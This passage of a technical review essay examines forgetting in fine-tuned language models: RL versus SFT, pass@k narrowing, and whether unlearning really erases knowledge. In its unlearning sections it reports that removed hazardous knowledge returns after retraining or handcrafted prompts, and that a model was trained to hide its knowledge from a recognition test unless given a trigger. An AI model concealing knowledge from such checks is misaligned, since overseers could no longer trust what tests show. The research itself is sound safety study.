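In the biography model, Zheng and colleagues traced the sudden drop to the direction of the weight changes. The first 150 training steps on new people changed the weights in almost the same subspace as the earlier training on questions. Later steps changed them in a very different subspace, especially in the bottom layers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the early steps undo the old task alignment.

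They therefore froze the bottom layers during the new training. Final accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and 77% when the training data included a fifth of the old examples. The retraining test had shown that about 96% of the answers were still recoverable, well above the accuracy that even the best of these methods preserved.

### Why old facts can disappear and return

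Palit and colleagues found that training a small transformer on new facts alone first hid the old facts and then brought many of them back. They initially trained the model on biographies of two groups, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, people in group A might come from one set of cities and people in group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists, with no further training on group A. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly.

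They explain this with a simple memory in which each fact has a key, made up of the person and the attribute in question. All keys share a component μ, and each also has a part e of its own:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The number α sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on one new fact moves the hidden states of all facts with similar keys. Since every key contains μ, the old states h all move together at first:

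dh/dt ≈ −α · (average error gradient of the new facts)

The shift favours answers from B's lists over the answers for group A, even though the differences between A's facts are intact. A normalisation layer makes this worse because it keeps the hidden state at a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Eventually the model has to tell the new facts apart, and the same effect interferes with this, so training reverses the shift. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the slow decline.

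Palit and colleagues tested this in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the output scores of A's facts from each fact's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. This split resembles the one Luo and colleagues found between fast suppression and slow loss in their artificial grammar, except that here the fast part can reverse without any old data.

Researchers who judge a fixed probe by its AUC would miss a shift like this. It changes every score by the same amount, so the AUC would stay the same while the model's recall collapsed.

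Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and tracked real facts it could already recall. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined, as in the small transformer. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall never recovered. A product's name gives some clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and the experiment covers only one pretrained model.

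Removing the strongest single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, even in the product experiment. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit requires the original weights, but one direction per matrix is probably too little to hold so many separate facts, so most of them probably remained in the fine-tuned weights. A question-by-question count after the same fine-tuning would have classified most of them as forgotten.

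## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually preserves more of a model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, even when both teach the new task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. RL raised accuracy on the new task while hardly changing the benchmark scores, whereas SFT's gains came with substantial drops in those scores. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a large drop. They found the same contrast in a robot model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

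Benchmark scores measure only a model's output, so we can't tell from them whether RL also damages the representations less than SFT does, or whether SFT mostly hides abilities that are still there.

### Why RL stays close to the starting model

Unlike SFT, which trains a model to imitate a teacher's answers, RL can reinforce only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. Researchers use the term "on-policy" for data that the model itself produces during training. In RL, a model's "policy" is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs.

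KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from the original π₀:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. Suppose a model has to multiply 7 by 8, and a teacher tends to write numbers as words.

| Answer | Before training | After idealised RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "56" | 40% | 72% | 5% |
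| "fifty-six" | 10% | 18% | 85% |
| "54" | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Both trained models are right 90% of the time. For RL the divergence is −0.24 − 0.06 + 0.80, or about 0.51. For SFT it is 0.83 − 0.21 + 0.80, or about 1.42. The SFT divergence is higher because SFT also reversed the model's preference between two correct answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. If a model discards its own wrong answers, the rest form the nearest fully correct distribution, and each training step moves the model towards it. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a simple geometric shape, which is generally not true for neural networks. The proof also swaps π and π₀ in the distance formula.

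### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

To test whether this distance explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits as odd or even and classifying pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone, in about 500 runs per method. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

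SFT on correct digit labels calculated to change the network least caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL. RL's advantage therefore depends on which answers the model learns from, and SFT can achieve it too.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relation between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, tasks and methods was 0.52, so a linear relation explains only about 27% of the variation. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge, using its own answers produced less divergence than using a teacher's (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). In their data, KL divergence separates RL from SFT well but doesn't reliably show which kind of SFT causes more forgetting.

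### What makes the difference in training

Chen and colleagues trained chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then measured the average drop on other tasks. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO is a common RL method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt, and REINFORCE is an older method without that comparison. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others in points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

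| Model and method | Instructions: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Arithmetic: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
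| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

With GRPO, both models learned far more arithmetic than with SFT and on average lost no performance on other tasks, so learning more doesn't by itself explain the losses under SFT. The models usually learned less with REINFORCE than with GRPO but also forgot little, which suggests that GRPO's scoring isn't what preserves old abilities.

RL developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting policy. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance of gains and drops, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models and robot model without one.

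RL may also preserve old abilities because it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with two methods. They found that RL on correct answers only preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that learns from right and wrong answers that the model didn't generate behaved like SFT. On-policy data is therefore the best-supported explanation.

To limit forgetting, the training data also have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on correct answers generated only once, by the model before fine-tuning, the model still forgot a great deal. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch was enough to keep forgetting mild or absent.

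Some of the apparent loss after SFT may be only a change of style. After SFT on the arithmetic game, the Llama model's win rate on a test of conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after RL it was 42.0%. A model that had lost some of its knowledge would still win occasionally, so a score of zero suggests that the model was answering everything as if it were an arithmetic puzzle. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would get it to converse normally again.

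Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that learning a teacher's style can cause wrong answers even if the teacher is always right. Their model answers yes or no, can word each answer in several ways, and outputs the wording with the highest score. Suppose the teacher always says "certainly" for yes but varies the wording for no. SFT then gives "certainly" a high score on prompts like the new task's. If an old prompt shares some of their features, "certainly" can outscore every way of saying no, even when no is correct. RL rewards all correct wordings equally. If the model starts with no preference among them and training uses exact average rewards, it never develops one, and its old answers stay correct.

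This proof covers a single linear output layer on fixed representations, so all the forgetting is output forgetting, and a refitted probe would score exactly as before. In real models SFT also changes the representations, so style can explain only part of the forgetting.

### Changes in weights and representations

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. The RL changes were spread across nearly all weight matrices. Although sparse, they had almost full rank, so they could affect nearly every direction in the space of hidden states.

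The source of the data also affected how many weights changed. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference to the share of unchanged weights (69.8% with it, 68.8% without).

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with about eight binary digits of precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change smaller than half that gap. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated RL with a more precise format, the model performed identically, but the sparsity was gone. The unchanged weights therefore show that RL's updates are small, not that RL changes only a special part of the network.

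Hidden states can also stay almost the same after RL. Tsatsos compared the states of four base models with those of versions trained only by RL. For the same prompt, the cosine between the two models' states averaged at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree or less. The AUC of a fixed probe for harmful requests changed by at most 0.002. In the distilled models, which were trained by SFT on another model's reasoning, the average cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96. Tsatsos points out that models this close to their bases cannot show what RL does in general. The comparison also came from a preliminary run with less complete records than his main study.

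Shenfeld and colleagues made a more balanced comparison, using RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. They gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether each paragraph's nearest neighbours in the hidden states were the same as in the base model. On a scale where 1 means the same local arrangement, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. This is good evidence that RL disturbs representations less, even for text unrelated to the training. But it doesn't show how much information SFT removed, because similarity can fall sharply while a refitted probe loses little accuracy, as Davari and colleagues found in image models.

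*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* looks for damage to circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task. It compares attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training on science questions. It identified 297 of the base model's 576 heads as the circuit for answering chemistry questions. By the end of training, 72.5% of these heads were still in the RL model's circuit, compared with 59.0% in the SFT model's.

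The difference is suggestive, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The circuits are large enough to overlap by chance. The SFT model's circuit contained about 265 heads, so a random set of that size would include 46% of the base circuit. For RL the figure is about 51%.
- The search used chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. Keeping those heads doesn't establish that the circuits for older abilities survived.
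- The RL model was a continuation of the SFT model, so the study did not compare two separate routes from the base model.

The RL model also had the larger KL divergence from the base model, even though it had forgotten less. This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the new task and the circuit study measured it on the old ones. But it is another sign that the distance between models' outputs is an incomplete guide to what happens inside the model.

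### Do RL models solve fewer kinds of problem?

RL may preserve unrelated abilities and still make a model's answers to its training task less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at the first but eliminates its rare successes on the second.

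| Model | Success rate on first | Success rate on second | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The RL model is much better with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the base model solves both problems most of the time.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and RL models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RL models led when k was small, but base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

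The base models seem to succeed through valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest solvable problems in one dataset. For 24 of the problems, the model had reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, and concluded that RL mostly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every k.

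Ordinary RL updates help explain the narrowing. A simple gradient step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. In the multiplication example, "56" would gain four times as much as "fifty-six", so the ratio between their probabilities would grow. The idealised result leaves out this effect and keeps the ratio fixed. A rare solution may also never appear among the few answers sampled for a prompt, and then RL cannot reward it.

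### Narrower outputs without narrower representations

A fall in pass@k is a form of output forgetting. It doesn't show that the model has lost the information it needs for the missing solutions. If RL in the two-problem example had reduced the success rate on the second problem to 0.05% instead of zero, its pass@128 would have fallen from 92% to 6%, even though the model could still solve it.

Small changes can have this effect because a solution consists of many tokens. If 20 decisive steps each become 20% less likely, the whole solution becomes about 87 times less likely. The representations could still be almost the same at every step.

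Evidence from actual models is consistent with this. Yue and colleagues took most of their mathematics models from SimpleRL-Zoo, and Tsatsos also studied RL models from that collection. RL models from this collection produced a narrower range of solutions than the base models, even though their hidden states for a set of safety prompts were nearly identical. However, Tsatsos recorded states while the models read short prompts, not while they worked through mathematics, so the states could have changed more when a model was producing a rare solution.

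Yue and colleagues also tried to restore the variety by making the RL model's sampling more random until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so less random sampling explains only part of the gap. A probe could help explain the rest by testing whether the hidden states still distinguish promising steps from dead ends on the problems that the RL model no longer solves.

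### Replies and results from longer training

Later results conflict on whether RL can also add solutions. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear case in which it did. A 27-billion-parameter model learned to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications, first by SFT and then by RL. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the SFT model might have caught up further with more attempts, but RL had not narrowed the range of problems solved.

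Gains on this scale seem to be unusual among models that already reason at length before RL. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, sampling eight answers per problem, and separated three sources of improvement: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong every time. The third source added at most 2.1 points on any test set, net of the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded. When Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, the result held up for 3.5% of them.

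Token limits can also make a model appear to have forgotten. One RL model learned to write longer answers, and the share it finished within about 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. A benchmark with that limit would count many of the unfinished answers as lost ability.

Much longer RL runs are the strongest challenge to the claim that RL only narrows. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which prolonged RL expanded the set of solvable problems, mostly where the starting model was weak. But in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sharp drop on a programming test, and other runs stopped improving as KL divergence suddenly rose. The remedy was to reset the optimiser and make the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a penalty tied to a fixed starting model eventually dominates training. After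 several resets, however, the penalty no longer keeps the model near its original base.

In Yang's comparison, the long-trained model ProRL v2 did better on physics at its training token limit, but all of the improvement came from finishing more answers. Longer training therefore changed its behaviour usefully, but the result is not clear evidence that the model learned new physics.

### How much of the advantage belongs to RL?

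KL penalties explain little of why RL preserves old abilities. RL preserved them in experiments without a KL penalty, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists successful reasoning systems that omit it. KL penalties also don't reliably protect the variety of solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably.

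Most of RL's advantage in these experiments comes from on-policy data, which supervised training can also use. Such data tend to produce small updates, which are largely how they protect against forgetting, so update size is not a rival explanation. Undertraining is not enough to explain the advantage, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy on the new task. The choice of tasks matters, since RL works best when the model already succeeds sometimes, and such tasks may need only a small change. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

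The effect of long runs is the least certain. The language-model comparisons of forgetting used one or two passes over their data. Mukherjee and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained by RL for more than 8,000 steps, and found 86% of its weights unchanged. This is encouraging, but rounding hides small changes, and the share of weights that change is weak evidence of which abilities survive. In the artificial grammar of Luo and colleagues, representations decayed long after the output had adapted. If noise has the same effect in RL, a short run could end before any of the loss appears.

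None of these studies probed a heavily RL-trained model for knowledge that its rewards didn't require. Tsatsos tested one property in models that training had barely changed, and the similarity and circuit measurements came from small models after short training. A better test could compare DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, using fixed and refitted probes at several points during training to look for languages, stored facts and other abilities that mathematics and programming rewards don't exercise. Comparing it with an SFT model that has the same accuracy on the new task would show whether RL still has an advantage after thousands of steps, and brief retraining could reveal knowledge that the probes miss.

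## What remains after knowledge is removed on purpose

In unlearning, developers fine-tune a model to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or facts that could help someone build a weapon, while trying to preserve everything else. Because forgetting is the goal rather than the usual unwanted side effect, unlearning is the strongest test of whether fine-tuning can erase knowledge. It has mostly failed to erase facts learned in pretraining, though it sometimes erases facts learned in later fine-tuning.

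### Two ways to remove knowledge

Many methods reverse ordinary training by raising the loss on the target data. Gradient difference combines this with normal training on data that the model should keep:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

The number α sets the weight given to the retained data. NPO, a later variant, treats the target answers as ones to avoid, and a cruder method trains the model on random incorrect answers.

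All of these reward wrong answers, which are different from ignorance. On a question with four options, a model that had never learned the answer would give the correct one a probability of about 25%. A model that reliably gives it 0.1% has a much higher loss but must still have some information about which answer to avoid.

Other methods disrupt the hidden states. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the states for text on the target topic away from their usual values in a few chosen layers, and keeps the states for other text close to theirs. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its states for harmful text become perpendicular to their original directions.

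### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Zheng and colleagues found in their biography experiment that retraining a model on data about some people restored its answers about others. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) had already applied this kind of test to unlearned models, retraining them on some of the removed facts and testing them on others.

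They define removal strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that the unlearned weights contain no information about Y. If the training data had given the year as 1949 instead of 1948, unlearning should still have produced the same weights, apart from random variation.

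To estimate this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another. They unlearned all the facts in a set, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and tuned each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

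Both accuracies were measured on the facts left out of retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers on three sets of facts learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and WMDP, a public set of questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge.

The questions had four options, so guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 70%, which is still more than four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

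Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of its knowledge of historical dates.

They also built a case in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The model had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it couldn't suppress the whole subject. Accuracy on the removed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

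A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't easily be divided into independent facts.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The exception in Deeb and Roger's results was a set of invented people whose birth years the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with gradient difference and with random incorrect answers. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, the latter two methods left almost nothing that retraining could recover.

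This result depended on a small detail of the data. The facts did come back with an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger corrected the error after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar contrast in two vision-language models. They compared knowledge of real faces and landmarks from pretraining with knowledge of invented people and landmarks added in fine-tuning. With identical NPO settings, accuracy on the added knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. Accuracy measures only the models' output, but the result fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

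Chew and colleagues explain that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes an added fact without damaging earlier knowledge, but no such starting point exists for a pretrained fact. Under their assumptions, removing enough pretrained knowledge always damages some other knowledge. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts because researchers can control them, but these facts are added by fine-tuning, so the benchmarks probably overstate how well the methods work.

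### Which parts of the model change

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for the change in its answers. They describe the output of each layer's MLP as a weighted sum:

M = Σ mᵢvᵢ

The value vectors vᵢ are part of the weights and are thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The coefficients mᵢ depend on the input and determine how strongly each vector contributes. Hong and colleagues removed well-known concepts such as Harry Potter from two models with 7 billion parameters. They then restored each type of component separately, five layers at a time, and measured how closely the output scores matched the original model's. On this measure, 0 means no recovery and 1 means a perfect match.

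Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last few layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs gave over 0.9. Unlearning had therefore changed how the model retrieved the value vectors, but had made almost no change to the vectors themselves that affected the answers.

The high scores are weaker evidence that the unlearned model can still find the facts, because the restored coefficients come from the original model and already reflect which vectors it selected. A network that had lost the ability to select the right vectors would score just as high.

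The lower layers often change little. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the hidden states for the same text stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the upper layers most.

Asking a different type of question can sometimes get around the unlearning. When Chew and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on classification questions with a picture fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. On text-only questions about the same kinds of concept, it fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%.

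### Why unrelated training can restore a concept

Models can regain removed knowledge when they are trained further on data that don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this effect in language models and notes that a model retrained from scratch without the removed data should ideally not show it.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the effect in two-layer networks so small that their knowledge can be read directly from the weights. Each network learned to respond when all the inputs in at least one of several groups were on. Each group, called a clause, stands for one concept. The researchers used three methods to remove a clause, checked that the network no longer detected it, and then trained the network further for up to 60 passes over the data. They counted a clause as recovered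 once the network detected it 80% of the time.

| Removal method | Median passes, trained on the removed clause | Median passes, trained only on other clauses | Networks that never recovered it from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Subtracting a task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation into a new network | 17 | – | 100% |

A task vector is the change in a network's weights from further training on one concept, and subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the old one using only data without the removed clause, so it is much like a control that never learned the clause. Training these new networks on other clauses never produced the missing one, so that training can't have taught the clause to the other networks either.

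The difference comes from how much each method changed the direction of the weights. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction switched the clause off with only a small change, leaving the weights at a cosine distance of at most 0.017 from the originals, which is almost the same direction. After distillation the distance was about 1, as it would be for unrelated directions.

To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues compared how the weights moved during recovery with how they moved during removal. Nearly all of the movement during recovery was along the same line. Random drift would have spread in other directions too, so they conclude that training on the remaining clauses moves the network back towards its original arrangement. Their measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along the line, but the clause's return suggests that the weights reversed direction.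 It isn't clear how far this explains recovery in language models, whose concepts overlap much more.

### Classifiers that never saw the class

*Erased, but Not Gone* studies image classifiers that have unlearned one of the ten classes in their dataset. To judge how much refitted probes recover from these classifiers, it uses ten control networks trained from scratch without the removed class. It also measures how long each network takes to relearn the class from five images, with relearning defined as 90% accuracy on new images. The methods named in the table are unlearning algorithms, and all of them reduce output accuracy on the class to about zero.

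| Network | Refitted probe on the removed class | Passes needed to relearn it | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | – | – |
| Trained without the class | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3) | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | Never (0 of 3) | – |
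| POUR-P | 83.4% | – | – |

Only the part of a score above the retrained controls' 45% is evidence that some knowledge remains. SSD scores 25 points above the controls, which is 47% of the 53-point gap between them and the original network. The share is 72% for POUR-P and only 2% for SCRUB. This calculation is similar to relative forgetting, with a retrained network as the floor.

Both the probe and the relearning test indicate that SSD and POUR-D left some information about the forgotten class in the network. The results conflict for Amnesiac, since a probe finds the class easily but the network never relearned it within the time allowed. SCRUB seems to relearn fastest, but by then it gets every image of the other classes wrong, so it has probably just learned to give the same answer for every image. Relearning time should therefore be reported with a check on the network's other abilities.

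The unlearned network's hidden states also differ from those of the retrained networks, even when the probe finds no excess. On images of the removed class, the CKA similarity between two retrained networks averages 0.80, while SCRUB's similarity to them is 0.52. SCRUB therefore did not reproduce the result of retraining, but a low CKA is not evidence that the network kept knowledge of the class.

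### Training a reader for every layer

For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the usual probe with a reader that writes whole answers. They copied the unlearned model's output layer, attached the copy to an earlier layer, and trained it on 80% of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then tested the reader on the other 20% and repeated the procedure at each layer.

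They begin with a proof that output and hidden states can come apart. A language model turns its final hidden state into a score for each token, and only the differences between scores affect its choice. If moving the state in some direction raises every score equally, information stored along that direction is invisible in the output. Let ε measure how far the effect departs from an equal rise, and let μ be the average position along this direction for a given answer. Then the output reveals at most

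ε² · Var(μ)

about the answer, while the hidden state contains at least

½ · log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

where N(μ) measures the spread of μ and τ² is the variance of the noise. If μ is normally distributed with variance 3, the noise variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, the state contains at least one bit and the output reveals less than a thousandth of a bit.

The proof shows that such hiding is possible, but not that any unlearning method does it. It also measures the hidden state by mutual information, which can be high even in an untrained network.

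On news articles that the model had memorised, NPO and two other methods cut word-for-word recall at the output to almost zero, but readers still recovered much of the text from several layers. For one question whose correct answer was 2005, three unlearned models output 2004, 2001 and 2000, while readers at layer 28 (in models with layers numbered 0 to 31) produced 2005 for all three. On the biology questions from WMDP, earlier linear probes had found little in models treated with RMU, but the readers found substantial leakage.

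Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model against probes, using a method called PARS that repeatedly fits probes at four layers and then changes the model to make them fail. Later retraining brought back less of the removed text after PARS than after NPO (a recall score of 26.8, against 41.5), which suggests that the probes had picked up something relevant to recovery. However, the retraining used part of the removed text. It must have taught the models some of that text as well, because two other methods ended with scores of 73.2 and 78.9, above the original model's 56.3.

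### A recognition test that finds nothing

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its method comes from the concealed-information test in forensic science. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

Dingeto gives a model a question with its possible answers and records the hidden state at the last token of each option. For questions that the model can answer, he computes

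w = average of (state for the correct option − mean state for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method treats the option whose state has the largest product with w as the one the model recognises. Guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time. On questions outside the models' knowledge, the method picked the correct option 28% to 40% of the time, probably because some answers can be inferred from the wording.

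Recognition stayed between 85% and 93% in models that researchers had trained to hide answers they could still give, but it fell sharply after unlearning. RMU lowered recognition in Gemma-2-9B from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, biology recognition fell from 85% to 36% with RMU and 38% with NPO, against a baseline of 35%. In Zephyr-7B it fell less, from 91% to 46% with RMU and 51% with NPO.

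When Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 34%. Recognition also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry, so the removal was only partly specific to cybersecurity.

### Testing the explanations

The conflict may arise because the trained readers supply some of the knowledge themselves. Dingeto's direction has only a few thousand numbers, too few to hold the answers to separate questions, while a copied output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights. One benchmark in Reisizadeh and colleagues' study has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so the reader was probably trained on other questions about the same people it was tested on. A language model gave the biology answers graded marks, so a reader that had learned the subject's vocabulary could earn some marks without giving the correct answer.

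The missing control is to run the same reader on a model that never learned the material. This would be easy for the invented authors, because models learn about them only in fine-tuning. Without this control, the size of the leakage is uncertain. The readers are unlikely to have supplied all the recovered information, though, since even fully retraining a model on independent birthdays barely helped it with birthdays it had never learned.

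Differences between models explain less of the disagreement than one might expect, since all three groups tested RMU on Zephyr-7B. Their results for that model are compatible: recognition fell only partially, readers found leakage, and Deeb and Roger restored most of the lost accuracy by retraining it. The sharper conflict concerns Gemma and Qwen, but only one of the groups reported this test on them.

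The remaining explanation is that recognizing a correct answer is different from storing the knowledge behind it. Dingeto's method measures whether the model, as it reads the options, forms an internal state that marks one of them as correct. RMU is designed to disrupt the model's internal states on text about the target topic, so it could prevent that state from forming while leaving most of the facts in the weights, where retraining can recover them. Deeb and Roger also note that probes do poorly on RMU models even though handcrafted prompts can still extract the removed knowledge.

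Those prompts are also a problem for Dingeto's classification of RMU as a method that erases knowledge. He counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, so by his standard at least some RMU models conceal knowledge instead. He doesn't dispute that light fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back.

One of his own experiments shows that the recognition test can miss knowledge a model still has. He trained a model to hide its answers from the test unless the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, recognition was 34%, against a baseline of 31%. With it, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. So although a positive result is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, a negative result is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased.

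### Models that never read the material

Models that never had the knowledge provide the clearest contrast. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, in some cases after a second check by a classifier. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents without a noticeable loss of other abilities.

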